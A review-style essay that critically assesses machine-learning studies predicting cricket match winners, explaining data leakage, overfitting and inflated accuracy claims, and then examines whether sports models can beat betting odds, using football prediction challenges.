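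The last step is to test the model on matches that weren't used to fit it. The best test uses later seasons, because a forecaster has to predict future matches. Many cricket studies use ten-fold cross-validation instead, which splits the matches at random into ten parts and predicts each part from the other nine. This makes good use of a small dataset, but it lets a model use results from 2015 to predict a match in 2010.

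### English T20, 2009 to 2014

Kampakis and Thomas left out ties, matches without a result and finals days, when the last three matches take place at one ground. That left 972 matches from 2003 to 2014. They tested their models on each season from 2009 onwards, a total of 635 matches, after fitting them to earlier matches.

They began with 31 team statistics at three levels. The first level includes a side's runs scored per over and runs conceded per over, and the second includes the difference between them, the net run rate. The third compares the two sides, so if the home side has a net run rate of +0.4 and the visitors have −0.2, the third-level statistic is 0.6. Third-level statistics were generally the most informative, and their relationship with results varied less from season to season.

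Naive Bayes predicted the winner correctly in 62.4% of the 635 matches, logistic regression in 60.1%, gradient boosting in 57.2% and random forests in 55.6%. The gap between the first two is about 15 matches, which could easily be luck. Random forests were about 43 matches behind naive Bayes, which is harder to attribute to luck.

Kampakis and Thomas then calculated 506 features from individual players' records, such as the combined strike rate of the top three batters. They took the 50 or so most strongly correlated with results, added the two best team features and removed the least useful until four remained. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 64.0%, or about nine more correct picks in six seasons. The 62.6% is for the same kind of team model as the 62.4% above, and the small difference is unexplained. Player features raised the accuracy of random forests from 55.6% to 58.1%, still below naive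 Bayes with team features alone.

Even the nine extra picks may be partly luck, because Kampakis and Thomas used the test seasons to choose their features. They averaged each feature's scores over 2006 to 2014, which includes all six test seasons, and kept the sets of features that gave the best test results. With hundreds of candidate features, some will look useful by chance. If 500 independent features were all worthless, the best of them would still pick about 55% of winners over the 826 matches from those nine seasons.

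This also weakens their finding that the model beat the bookmakers' favourites, which they call surprising because similar studies usually find the opposite. The bookmakers set their odds before each match, whereas the researchers chose features knowing which had worked. Reliable odds were also available only from 2011, which leaves 404 matches and a margin of error of about five percentage points on each accuracy figure.

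### The older IPL studies

Singhvi and colleagues collected 5,390 T20 matches but used only the 796 from the IPL, where fewer player statistics were missing. They described each of the 22 players with 16 numbers, giving 352 features per match. Using all 352, their ten methods predicted the winner correctly in 50% to 53% of matches. Combining each player's numbers into one batting score and one bowling score raised the best result to 56.6%, and removing weak features one by one raised it to 59.0%.

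Their biggest improvement came from rating players by the quality of their opponents. They modelled the score of batter i against bowler j as

score = A + aᵢ − bⱼ + error

where A is the average, a is the batter's rating and b is the bowler's. Runs against a good bowler therefore count for more, much as an Elo rating gives more credit for beating a strong team. Single methods using these ratings were right 57% to 64% of the time, and a combination of all of them reached 64.6%.

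Some of the gain from adjusting for the opposition may not be available to a real forecaster, though the adjustment itself is sensible. Singhvi and colleagues weighted each performance by how close in time it was to the latest match in the dataset, which suggests that they gave each player a single rating based on the whole period. If so, the ratings partly reflect the results they were used to predict.

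Kapadia, Abdel-Jaber and colleagues (2020), in *Sport analytics for cricket game results using machine learning*, used about 630 IPL matches from 2008 to 2017 to build models predicting whether the home side would win, and others predicting whether the toss winner would. For the home side, naive Bayes reached 57% accuracy, decision trees with a regression model at the end of each branch 56%, random forests 54% and KNN 52%. Judging by their error counts, home sides won about 54% of the matches, so only two of the four methods did better than always picking the home side, and only slightly. Kapadia and colleagues call the accuracy unacceptable.

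For the toss winner, KNN reached 62% and naive Bayes 52%. The 62% is doubtful because the features listed in the study include whether a side won by runs or by wickets, which nobody knows before the match. Combined with the toss result and the decision to bat or field, that would reveal the winner.

Tripathi, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of IPL matches using Machine Learning while tackling ambiguity in results*, compared eight methods on the 2008 to 2019 seasons. Accuracy ranged from 53.5% for KNN to 60.0% for random forests. The random forests' true accuracy is probably a little lower, because the researchers tried more than 1,200 settings for them and one feature ranked teams using head-to-head results from the whole period.

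They also noticed that a model's predicted winner could change when they swapped the order of the two teams. It might predict a Kolkata win for "Kolkata against Punjab" and a Punjab win for "Punjab against Kolkata". They added a mirrored copy of every match to the training data and counted contradictory predictions as wrong. XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, still gave contradictory predictions for 7.1% of matches. Logistic regression avoids the problem if every feature is a difference between the two sides and there is no constant term, because swapping the teams then changes the first-listed team's predicted probability of winning from p to 1 − p.

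*Predicting Outcome of Indian Premier League (IPL) Matches Using Machine Learning* (Lamsal and Choudhary, 2018) reports the highest IPL accuracy among these studies, 71.7%. Lamsal and Choudhary trained six classifiers on seasons up to 2017 and predicted the 60 matches of 2018 just after the toss. A neural network got 43 right, logistic regression and random forests each got 41, and naive Bayes got 30.

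Lamsal and Choudhary tested their models on a season after the training data, but the forecasts weren't fully pre-match. They measured each side's strength from its players' points over a whole season and used that figure for every match in it, so each forecast drew on points from that match and later ones. The test sample is also tiny, and the neural network and logistic regression differ by two correct predictions.

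A model with much more information did no better. *Modelling First Innings Totals in T20 Cricket* (Gilbert, 2023) predicted IPL winners at the halfway point, when the first side's total is known. Logistic regression was the best of eight methods, with 70.3% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.20 in the 2022 season. Both samples are small, but a pre-match model should not normally match one given the chasing side's target.

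### What newer work has changed

Recent studies use more matches and better measures of individual players. Sharma's *Stats & Stumps* used 1,029 T20 internationals between the leading countries and gave players points for each performance. For example, a batter who is out for 40 from 28 balls, with three fours and two sixes, earns 6.7 points, and a bowler who takes two wickets and concedes 6.85 runs an over earns 6.8. Sharma then adjusted each player's average for the ground.

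Picking the side with more points was right 64% of the time. Logistic regression, which can give more weight to the top batters, averaged 68.3%. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates wins from defeats, averaged 67.4%, and random forests averaged 66.1%. The study's headline figure of 70.2% is the best of 30 runs.

These results are not directly comparable with those from the IPL, because national sides probably differ more in strength. The player averages are also not limited by date, so they may include the match being predicted and later ones. Two of Sharma's four example forecasts gave the eventual winner a chance of only 50.5% and 50.6%, but both count as correct picks.

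Some new papers still report results in ways that make skill hard to judge. Ajitha, Namratha and colleagues (2025), in *Winning the IPL with Data*, state in their abstract that random forests beat simpler methods on F1, but give no figure or baseline there. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted wins that were wins) with recall (the share of actual wins that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

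If home sides win 54% of matches, always predicting a home win has a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.70. A rule that uses no information about the teams can therefore have a high F1.

The strongest recent test of forecasts on later matches comes from Test cricket. Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee used matches up to June 2021 to estimate starting ratings and the effects of home advantage and the toss. They then forecast matches in two championship cycles, updating the ratings after each match. Home sides had won 66% of decided matches in the training period (83 of 125). The model's accuracy was well above that in the first cycle, at 77.6%, but slightly below it in the second, at 62.1%.

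Even this test isn't entirely independent, because they chose the scale of the ratings, like the shrinkage, using the cycles they were forecasting. Nearby values do almost as well, so this probably made little difference. A bigger limitation is that the model doesn't forecast draws, which a real forecaster of Tests has to do.

Forecasts published during a season are harder to adjust afterwards. sheets.works' *We simulated IPL 2026* (2026) combined ratings of each squad's batting, bowling and all-rounders with the venue, home advantage and discussion on social media. At one point in the season, it had picked 27 of 56 winners. Pandit's *IPL 2026 War Room* (2026) reports 52.7% accuracy for a model built on 1,169 IPL matches. Neither is a formal study, and 56 matches are too few to rule out real skill. Still, both models' accuracy was close to that of a coin toss, although they used far more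 data than the early studies.

### The results side by side

The table gives the best result from each test. The intervals account only for luck in the test matches, not for leakage or for choosing the best of several models. Where an IPL study has no baseline, the table uses the league's long-run home win rate of 53%.

| Study | Matches tested | Test | Best accuracy | 95% interval | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
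| Kampakis and Thomas | 635, English T20 | Later seasons | 64.0% | 60–68% | Bookmakers' favourite, somewhat lower |
| Singhvi and colleagues, player statistics | 796, IPL | Cross-validation | 59.0% | 56–62% | Home side, 53% |
| Singhvi and colleagues, player ratings | 796, IPL | Cross-validation | 64.6% | 61–68% | Home side, 53% |
| Kapadia and colleagues, home side | About 630, IPL | Cross-validation | 57% | 53–61% | Home side, 54% |
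| Kapadia and colleagues, toss winner | About 630, IPL | Cross-validation | 62% | 58–66% | Toss winner, 51% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | About 750, IPL | Cross-validation | 60.0% | 57–64% | Home side, 53% |
| Lamsal and Choudhary | 60, IPL | Later season | 71.7% | 60–83% | Home side, 53% |
| Sharma | Up to 1,029, T20 internationals | Repeated runs | 68.3% | 65–71% at best | Side with more player points, 64% |
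| Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee, 2021–23 | 58, Tests with a winner | Later matches | 77.6% | 67–88% | Elo, 65.5% |
| Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee, 2023–25 | About 65, Tests with a winner | Later matches | 62.1% | 50–74% | Elo, 62.1% |
| sheets.works | 56, IPL | Live season | 48% | 35–61% | Home side, 53% |

Most of the models probably have some skill, but they usually beat a simple rule by only a small margin. The two IPL tests on later seasons cover only 116 matches in total, and their accuracy differs widely, at 71.7% and 48%. The larger IPL studies all use cross-validation, so there is still no good estimate of how often a model can pick IPL winners in future seasons.

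The ranking of methods also varies between studies. Naive Bayes came first in English T20 and last in the 2018 IPL test, while random forests came last in English T20 and first in the study by Tripathi and colleagues. If one method were much better suited to cricket, it should come first more often.

### Why more features add so little

Cricket provides few results to learn from. Each weight that a logistic regression estimates is partly luck, which makes its forecasts of new matches slightly worse. With n training matches and no correction for luck, the average cost is roughly

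increase in log loss per weight = 1 ÷ (2n)

Lamsal and Choudhary had data on 634 matches, so estimating each weight in a model worsens its expected log loss by about 0.0008. In a league where true chances vary evenly between 30% and 70%, forecasting with those chances would improve log loss by only about 0.027 compared with always forecasting 50%. Estimating about 34 useless weights would cancel that improvement.

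A model can easily exceed that number. Lamsal and Choudhary's data included 13 teams, so a model needs 12 yes-or-no features to identify the home team, 12 for the visitors and 12 for the toss winner. The toss decision and two measures of team strength bring the total to 39, not counting the stadiums. Their neural network had three layers of ten units, so it had at least 631 adjustable numbers, about one for every match in the dataset. They used a penalty to keep its weights small, which limits overfitting.

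Tripathi and colleagues report accuracy on both the training matches and the test matches, which shows how much of what the models learned was luck:

| Method | Training matches | Test matches | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 78.1% | 55.4% | 22.7 |
| Random forest | 66.0% | 60.0% | 6.0 |
| Logistic regression | 61.1% | 57.8% | 3.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 60.8% | 58.2% | 2.6 |

Of these four models, XGBoost fitted past matches most closely but was the least accurate on new ones. The random forest did well partly because its settings limited each tree to three levels of questions. Flexible methods can work on small datasets, but only if the modeller restricts them enough to make them behave more like simple ones.

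Even one badly estimated number can make a model's forecasts much worse. When Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee fitted the scale of their ratings to the 125 decided Tests in the training period, they got about 6, which pushed most forecasts close to 0% or 100%. Forecasts for later matches were much better with a scale of 20.

Ball-by-ball records are less useful for predicting winners than their size suggests. Pandit's data cover 1,169 matches and 278,205 deliveries, or about 238 per match. The deliveries can improve estimates of how good each player is, but a model still has only 1,169 results from which to learn how the players' abilities combine to win matches.

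Many features also repeat information that the model already has. A team with good batters usually has a good run rate and a good win record, so adding the batters' averages tells the model little. Some features are even the same number in disguise. The ODI study values bowlers by multiplying runs conceded per over by balls bowled per wicket. The balls cancel out:

(6 × runs ÷ balls) × (balls ÷ wickets) = 6 × runs ÷ wickets

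Multiplying a bowler's economy rate by their strike rate gives six times their bowling average, so apart from special rules for bowlers with short records, combining the two statistics adds nothing to using the average alone. One of the bowling measures that Kampakis and Thomas tried multiplies the same two statistics by the average, so it ranks bowlers in the same order as the average does.

New information would be more useful, but it is often unavailable when forecasts need it most. IPL players change teams through auctions, so a team's results from three years ago may describe a largely different squad. Using only the current season avoids that problem but leaves few matches to analyze. After seven matches, a team's win rate has a standard error of about 19 percentage points.

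The main advantage of player records over team records is that they remain useful when a player changes teams. But new players have no record in the competition, and those who join county sides can be experienced overseas professionals or young local players. Kampakis and Thomas found that these two groups performed very differently in their first matches, so they used the average for a batter's group until the batter had played four games. They couldn't do this for bowlers, because nobody knows before a match exactly who will bowl or for how many overs.

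The relationship between the features and the results can change too. In English T20, home advantage seemed to disappear in some seasons, and the link between run rates and winning differed from its usual pattern in 2010. Most of Kampakis and Thomas's models did badly that year and, to a lesser extent, in 2013. Some versions did much better in those two seasons but worse in the others, and their average accuracy was lower. A forecaster would have needed to know before the season which version to use.

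## Why do some studies report 80 to 95 percent accuracy?

Credible pre-match models pick the winner in 55% to 64% of T20 league matches, but some published cricket models score 80% or more. Some of these forecast during the match, which is legitimate but much easier. Others use information that nobody had before the match, or get much of their score by luck.

Even a forecaster who knew every side's true chance of winning could be right 88% of the time only if favourites had, on average, an 88% chance of winning. In a league that uneven, the strongest side should win at least 12 of its 14 league matches, but the best IPL teams in 2026 won nine.

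### Inputs that reveal the result

Data leakage means building or testing a model with information that would not have been available when the forecast was due. The most damaging form is target leakage. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for medical and biological data, defines it as an input that carries direct information about the outcome.

Public files of IPL results make this mistake easy. Like the data that Kapadia and colleagues used, they show whether the winner won by runs or by wickets. If Mumbai won the toss and chose to bat, and the margin was 20 runs, Mumbai must have won, because only the side batting first can win by runs. A decision tree can learn this rule in a few splits and get almost every match right. Tripathi and colleagues removed the margins for this reason. They also removed the player-of-the-match award, which usually goes to someone on the winning side.

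Statistics from the match itself can leak almost as much about the result. For example, the IPL models by Nagpal and colleagues used each side's batting statistics from the match being classified.

Some leaks do little harm. The same files record whether officials used the Duckworth–Lewis method to reset a target after rain. Nobody knows that before the match, but it gives little indication of which side won.

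### Averages that include the match

A subtler mistake is to describe a team or player by a full-season average, because that average includes the match being predicted. Suppose every IPL match were a coin flip, so that no real forecast could be right more than half the time. Two sides play 14 matches each, including one against each other. An analyst "predicts" that match by picking the side with more wins over the whole season, and guesses if they finished level.

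Let D be the match winner's wins in its other 13 matches minus the loser's. The winner gets one extra win from the match itself, so the pick is right whenever D is zero or more, and half the time when D is −1:

accuracy = P(D ≥ 0) + ½ × P(D = −1) = 0.577 + 0.072 = 0.65

The method appears to pick 65% of winners in a league where prediction is impossible, because each side's average includes the match being predicted. This leak shrinks as the average covers more matches. With 100 matches per side instead of 14, the apparent accuracy would be 56%.

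Lamsal and Choudhary calculated team strengths for every match from full-season player points. They acknowledge that the strengths should change after each match and expect that this would have raised their accuracy. Updating the strengths would have made the forecasts more realistic, but accuracy could just as easily have fallen, because the strengths would no longer include points from the match being predicted or from later matches.

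Gilbert avoids the problem by calculating each player's pre-match rating from earlier matches only. A newcomer starts with the average rating for players of the same role and background (Indian or foreign), and the player's own record gradually replaces it over five matches. Gilbert calculates typical scores at each stadium in the same way.

### Training on later matches

A random split can leak information even if every input is known before the match, because the training data can include matches played after those in the test set. Before the seventh match of a team's 14-match season, a real forecaster has six results from that season, which give a win rate with a standard error of about 20 percentage points. In ten-fold cross-validation, the training data contain about 12 of the team's other 13 results, which reduces the standard error to about 15 points. The model can therefore estimate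 the team's strength that season more precisely than anyone could have at the time.

The ODI study *Winner prediction in an ongoing one day international cricket match* has a similar weakness. It chose 340 matches for testing at random from 2004 to 2022 and rated players on training matches from the whole period. A young batter's rating in a 2006 match could therefore include runs scored in 2020.

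Studies in other fields suggest that this kind of leakage usually raises scores modestly. *RainCheck* (2026) forecast rain in Bangladesh and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen wet day a higher probability of rain than a randomly chosen dry one. A model given only the weather station and the date scored 0.849 when the test years came after the training years, and 0.867 with a random split. The random split let it learn from other stations' rainfall on the same day, much as a cricket model can learn from other matches in the same season.

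The leak can be much larger in ball-by-ball data, where each match provides more than 200 rows with the same winner. If an analyst splits the rows at random, nearly every match will be in both the training and the test data. A flexible model can then use the venue and target to link a test row to training rows from the same match, which are labelled with the winner. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a similar problem in software, where lines of code added at the same time often have the same outcome. Its model ranked pairs of lines correctly 83% of the time when related lines could be in both the training and the test data, but only 72% when it was trained on earlier data and tested on later data.

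Leakage may not explain all of such a drop. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) points out that forward tests often train on less data, which also lowers accuracy. It separates the two effects by running a random split with the same amount of training data as the forward test.

A random split can also hide changes in the sport. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (Mishra, 2026) reports that teams batting second in the IPL scored 1.34 runs a ball from 2008 to 2023 and 1.60 from 2024 to 2026. A model trained only on the earlier seasons has to predict later matches despite that jump, as a real forecaster would, but with a random split its training data would already include matches from the higher-scoring seasons.

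### Picking the best of many results

Trying many models on the same test matches and reporting the best one also inflates the reported accuracy. The table shows the average best score if the models have no predictive skill and guess independently.

| Models tried | Best accuracy on 60 matches | Best accuracy on 750 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 58% | 52% |
| 100 | 66% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 56% |

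Real models often make the same predictions, so selecting the best of them usually raises accuracy by less than this. Tripathi and colleagues tried more than 3,600 settings for XGBoost alone and chose settings to maximise accuracy on the test matches, yet their best result for any method was 60%. Selection alone cannot explain 88% accuracy on hundreds of matches.

The usual remedy is to choose the model on a separate set of matches and use the test set only once. The ODI study did this, using 259 matches to choose settings and 340 for the final test. Gilbert tuned each of eight methods on earlier seasons but picked the best one by its results in the test season, so that method's 70.3% is probably slightly too high.

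A worthless model can reach 80% accuracy by chance if the test set is very small. Predicting by coin toss would get at least eight of ten matches right 5.5% of the time. If 20 researchers each predicted ten matches this way, there would be about a 68% chance that at least one could report an accuracy of 80% or more.

### Swapping the two teams

Tripathi and colleagues' accuracy figures also depend on how they treated predictions that changed when they swapped the order of the two teams. The share of matches affected ranged from 0.24% for a support vector machine to 7.1% for XGBoost.

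A contradictory prediction is right in one order and wrong in the other, but they always counted it as wrong. Testing each match in only one order would give, on average,

accuracy in one order = reported accuracy + ½ × share of contradictory matches

For XGBoost that is 55.4 + 3.5 = 58.9%, the same as logistic regression (57.8 + 1.1 = 58.9%). XGBoost's poor result therefore came largely from its contradictions.

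One way to remove them is to run the model in both orders and average the results. Write p(A, B) for the forecast chance that A wins when A is listed first. Then

A's chance = [p(A, B) + 1 − p(B, A)] ÷ 2

Suppose a model gives Kolkata a 55% chance of winning when Kolkata is listed first, and Punjab a 52% chance when Punjab is listed first. The second forecast leaves Kolkata with a 48% chance, so Kolkata's average is (55% + 48%) ÷ 2 = 51.5%, and Punjab's is 48.5%.

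Training on mirrored copies of matches can cause leakage. If an analyst copies the matches before splitting them, the training data may contain the mirror image of a test match, including its result. Tripathi and colleagues used mirrored copies but avoided this problem by splitting the matches first.

### An IPL model with 88% accuracy

Srikantaiah, Khetan and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of IPL Match Outcome Using Machine Learning Techniques*, report 88.1% accuracy for random forests. Their other methods did far worse, with logistic regression at 51.4%, KNN at 49.3%, linear regression at 44.1% and a support vector machine at 32.6%. An accuracy of 32.6% is much too low for a choice between two sides, which suggests that the models chose from every team in the league and sometimes named one that wasn't playing.

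The paper's own cross-validation contradicts the 88.1%. Across ten groups of 75 or 76 matches, the random forest's accuracy ranged from 43% to 58% and averaged 49.9%, no better than picking the winner at random.

Luck cannot explain the difference. Srikantaiah and colleagues tested on 30% of their data, or about 227 of the 756 matches. If the true accuracy were 50%, a score of 88.1% on 227 matches would be more than 11 standard errors above it. Reporting the best of five methods would typically add only about four percentage points.

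Leakage is possible but unconfirmed. The data include the winning margin and the player of the match, which are known only after play, and the paper doesn't list the exact inputs to the random forest. Its conclusion lists the teams, venue, city, toss winner and toss decision as the main factors, all of which a forecaster could know just before play. If the model had also used the margin in cross-validation, its accuracy there should also have been very high.

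Another possibility is that the 88.1% includes matches the model was trained on, where flexible methods often do much better. Whatever the cause, the cross-validation result is the better guide to how the model would perform in practice.

Srikantaiah and colleagues also cite an earlier IPL study by Agrawal and colleagues that reports accuracies of 95.96%, 97.97% and 98.98%. These match 95, 97 and 98 correct predictions out of 99. Predicting 98 of 99 T20 results correctly before the matches would be astonishing, but it would be easy for a model that had the winning margin as an input. The accuracy alone doesn't prove that the study used the winning margin.

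Other IPL studies using random forests have not reported similar accuracy. Tripathi and colleagues' 60% is among the better results, and Ajitha and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.586, lower than you would typically get by always predicting a home win.

### Forecasts made during a match

An accuracy of 85% can be perfectly genuine if the forecast comes late enough. Suppose two equal sides play, and let s be the share of the variation in the final margin that play so far has settled. If the swings follow a normal distribution, picking the side that is ahead is right with probability

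accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√s) ÷ π

| Share of variation settled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% |

A forecaster would reach 80% accuracy once about 65% of the variation was settled. Halfway through a cricket match, we would expect accuracy below 75%, because only one side has batted and a high total may just reflect an easy pitch.

The ODI study made a forecast at the start of every over, using the runs, wickets and balls remaining, the sides' relative strength, the toss and the home side. *Dynamic Winner Prediction in Twenty20 Cricket*, by Viswanadha, Sivalenka and colleagues, made forecasts only during the second innings of IPL matches. They trained their model on five seasons, used the next to choose its settings and tested it on the two after that. Gilbert made one forecast per match, after the first side had finished batting.

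| Moment | ODI study | Viswanadha and colleagues, IPL | Gilbert, IPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first ball | About 62% | – | – |
| Late in the first innings | Up to 70% | – | – |
| Start of the chase | About 65% | 65.8% | 70.3% |
| Late in the chase | About 85% | 84.2% | – |

The three figures for the start of the chase are compatible, since Gilbert's test covered only 74 matches and has a 95% interval from 60% to 81%. The ODI study's dip from 70% to 65% between innings is odd, because knowing the first-innings total should not make forecasts worse. The study fitted a separate model to each innings, and the second may not have suited the start of a chase well.

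Gilbert's results show how much the first total matters. In the training seasons, sides batting first lost 49 of 51 matches when they scored fewer than 119 and won 22 of 24 when they scored more than 218. For Chennai's opening match against Kolkata in 2022, the model gave Chennai a 20% chance of avoiding defeat with a total of 117, 40% with 145, 60% with 168 and 80% with 195. Chennai scored 131, which gave them a 29% chance, and they lost.

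In the ODI study, accuracy peaked around the 43rd over of the chase and then fell, because one-sided matches had often finished by then and the remaining ones were mostly close. Some IPL matches also finish early. Viswanadha and colleagues' percentages match 75 correct predictions out of 114 at the start of the chase and 69 out of 82 after 19 overs, which suggests that 32 matches had already ended.

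Their average over the whole chase was 75.7%, compared with 69.4% for a model that used only the runs, wickets and balls remaining, so knowing the sides' strength still helped after the chase had begun. The 75.7% is slightly inflated, probably by at most about one percentage point, because it includes forecasts made after the 20th over, when the match had ended.

Mishra's study, the largest recent test of IPL chases, uses 998 chases from 2008 to 2023 for training and 164 from 2024 to 2026 for testing. It scores the predicted probabilities after each ball instead of counting correct picks.

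| Forecast during the chase | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Same probability every time | 0.250 |
| Ball-by-ball probability model | 0.149 |
| XGBoost with all inputs | 0.149 |
| Logistic regression, required run rate only | 0.140 |
| Logistic regression, several inputs | 0.135 |

The best model cut the Brier score by 46%, and most of that improvement came from the runs needed per over. Before a match, even knowing each team's true chance of winning would cut the score by only about 5% in a league where those chances are spread evenly between 30% and 70%.

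Of Mishra's XGBoost models, the one with all the inputs fitted the training seasons most closely but did worst on the later seasons. Mishra attributes this to the first-innings total, which let the model learn what counted as a good score in the older, lower-scoring seasons.

The ball-by-ball model estimates the chance of each outcome from the next delivery, then works backwards from the end of the match to find the chance of winning. It treats deliveries as independent once the score is known, but high-scoring balls tend to come in short bursts, so its forecasts are too extreme. In the training seasons, sides needing 10 to 12 runs an over won 29% of the time, while the model's average forecast for them was 18%.

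Some in-play models have the opposite fault. *Applications of higher order Markov models and Pressure Index* (2025) reports forecasts for T20 chases that were mostly close to the actual win rates but too low for near-certain wins. In one set of match situations, teams given an average 91.5% chance of winning won 98.2% of the time.

In-play studies can look more precise than they are. Mishra's test data contain 18,010 balls but only 164 results, because every ball in a chase has the same result. If a model were right on 75% of those balls, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points if each ball were treated as independent, but 3.4 points if each match were counted once. Mishra therefore resamples whole matches when comparing models.

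### Checks for a reader

- Find out when the model made its forecast: before the toss, after it or during play.
- Look for inputs that nobody could have known then, such as winning margins, awards or full-season averages.
- Check that every test match came after the training matches, and that no match has rows in both sets.
- Count the test matches, not the balls, and ask how many models and settings the researchers tried on them.
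- Compare the result with a simple rule, such as always picking the home side, on the same matches.
- See whether cross-validation or a later season gives a similar accuracy.
- Swap the two teams and check that the predicted winner stays the same.

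## Can any machine-learning forecaster beat the betting market?

Even a model that passes all of those checks may do no better than the betting odds, which are usually the hardest baseline to beat. A model can beat them by giving more accurate probabilities than the odds imply, or by helping a gambler make a profit after the bookmaker's margin. A few models have produced probabilities as accurate as the market's, but there is little good evidence that any of them makes a lasting profit.

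### Why a good forecaster can lose money

If a bet at decimal odds d has a chance p of winning,

expected profit per £1 staked = p × d − 1

Suppose a model picks football favourites at odds of 1.55 and is right 60% of the time. A gambler who follows it with 100 bets of £10 stakes £1,000 and gets back £930 (60 × £15.50), a loss of £70. The gambler would break even only if the model were right 64.5% of the time (1 ÷ 1.55). Another gambler who backs outsiders at 2.70 and wins only 40% of the bets would make £80 on the same stakes.

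Better probabilities than the market's don't guarantee a profit either, because the odds include a margin. If a bet has two outcomes priced as equally likely and the margin is 5%, each pays 1 ÷ 0.525 = 1.905 times the stake. If a model correctly gives one of them a 52% chance, the expected profit from backing it is 0.52 × 1.905 − 1 ≈ −0.01, a loss of about 1% of the stake.

Log loss gives a rough idea of how big a lead a model needs. If a gambler spreads a whole bankroll over every possible result in proportion to the model's probabilities, the logarithm of the bankroll grows on average by

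market's log loss − model's log loss − ln(1 + margin)

per match. With a 5.3% margin, the last term is 0.052. In Serie A, the closing odds led Pitcan's goals model by only 0.024, so a model would have to lead the odds by more than twice as much. A gambler who bets only when a price looks wrong can manage with a smaller average lead.

A bettor who bets only when a model disagrees with the market will often be betting on the model's errors. If the model's typical error is twice the market's, and the two errors are independent, the best estimate lies only 1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 20% of the way from the market's probability to the model's. If the model's probability is 60% and the market's is 50%, the best estimate is 52%, which is too small an advantage to cover a 5% margin. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gambler Bill Benter dealt with this problem in Hong Kong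 horse racing. He combined his model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, and bet only where the combined estimate still showed an advantage.

Calibration therefore matters more to a gambler than accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (Galekwa, Tshimula and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which models tuned for calibration earned much higher returns than models tuned for accuracy.

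### The public football challenges

Football has the best public test of machine learning against the odds. In the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge, entrants received the scores of more than 216,000 matches from 52 leagues and had to forecast 206 upcoming matches. The data included no odds, line-ups or match statistics other than goals.

The organisers used the ranked probability score (RPS), which for football simplifies to

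RPS = ½ × [(p_H − o_H)² + (p_A − o_A)²]

where p_H and p_A are the forecast chances of a home win and an away win, and each o is 1 if that result happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who knew only how often each result occurs in Serie A would average about 0.228 there.

Bunker, Yeung and Fujii (2024), in *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction*, collected the results of the challenge along with those of later studies that used the same data:

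| Forecast | Timing | Correct out of 206 | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers' odds | Before the matches | 107 | 0.2020 |
| XGBoost with football ratings | Challenge entry | 108 | 0.2063 |
| Bayesian network with football ratings | Challenge entry | 106 | 0.2083 |
| Bradley–Terry and goals models | Challenge entry | 111 | 0.2087 |
| K-nearest neighbours with football ratings | Challenge entry | 104 | 0.2149 |
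| Elo ratings, adapted to allow for draws | Later study | 106 | 0.2035 |
| CatBoost with football ratings | Later study | 115 | 0.1925 |

None of these leading entries gave better probabilities than the odds, although two of them picked more winners. The best came close even though it used only past scores. Its lead over the 0.228 forecast was about five-sixths of the odds' lead.

CatBoost, another form of gradient boosting, is the only method in the table that beat the odds. But its developers published after the results were known, and it got only eight more matches right than the bookmakers' favourites. With 206 matches, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is about seven percentage points either way. The result would be more convincing if the same model had beaten the odds on matches played after publication.

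A similar challenge took place in 2023, but its results came too late for the review by Bunker and colleagues.

### Machine learning against goals models

Most goals models use the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance that a team expected to score λ goals scores exactly k:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

A team expected to score 1.5 goals has a 33% chance of scoring exactly one, and a team expected to score 1.1 has a 33% chance of scoring none. If the two teams' scores are independent, the chance of a 1–0 win for the first team is about 11%. Each team's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of all the scores in which it is ahead.

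*Match predictions in soccer* compared a Poisson model with a neural network and a random forest on more than 14,000 matches from the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Each model forecast the goal difference from the goals the two teams had scored and conceded in their other matches that season.

| Model | Log loss for goal difference |
|---|---|
| Same forecast for every match | 2.08 |
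| Random forest | 1.92 |
| Neural network | 1.91 |
| Poisson model | 1.90 |

The gap between the neural network and the Poisson model is smaller than its margin of error. Giving the neural network more inputs made almost no difference. Some of the "other matches" came later in the season, so these scores aren't from true forecasts, but all three methods had the same advantage.

The paper also found no systematic change in teams' strength during a season, which may be why methods that model complicated patterns in recent form gain so little. The total number of goals was even harder to forecast. The best models scored 1.88, against 1.90 for giving every match the same forecast.

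### Adding expert previews

Text might add information that scores alone don't provide. In *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football*, Beal, Middleton and colleagues (2020) used the Guardian's previews of 1,770 Premier League matches. They converted the sentences about each team into word counts and trained a random forest on those counts.

Using the text alone, the model predicted 53.5% of results correctly, compared with 59.1% for a well-known goals model from 1997. A second random forest, which combined both models' probabilities with the bookmakers' odds, reached 63.2%. Without the text, its accuracy was 7% lower.

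The gain is surprisingly large, because bookmakers have access to the same Guardian previews and their odds should already reflect most of what the previews contain. The bookmakers' favourites also did unusually badly in this test, winning less often than the 1997 goals model's picks, whereas in Serie A the closing odds beat a similar model. The test used 300 matches from each of three later seasons, but Beal and colleagues didn't report whether bets based on the model would have made money.

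### How to judge a claim of profit

Luck affects profits even more than accuracy. At roughly even odds, the standard deviation of the return on a £1 bet is about £1. To detect a true profit of 3% with the usual 80% power takes

n = (2.8 × 1 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 8,700 bets

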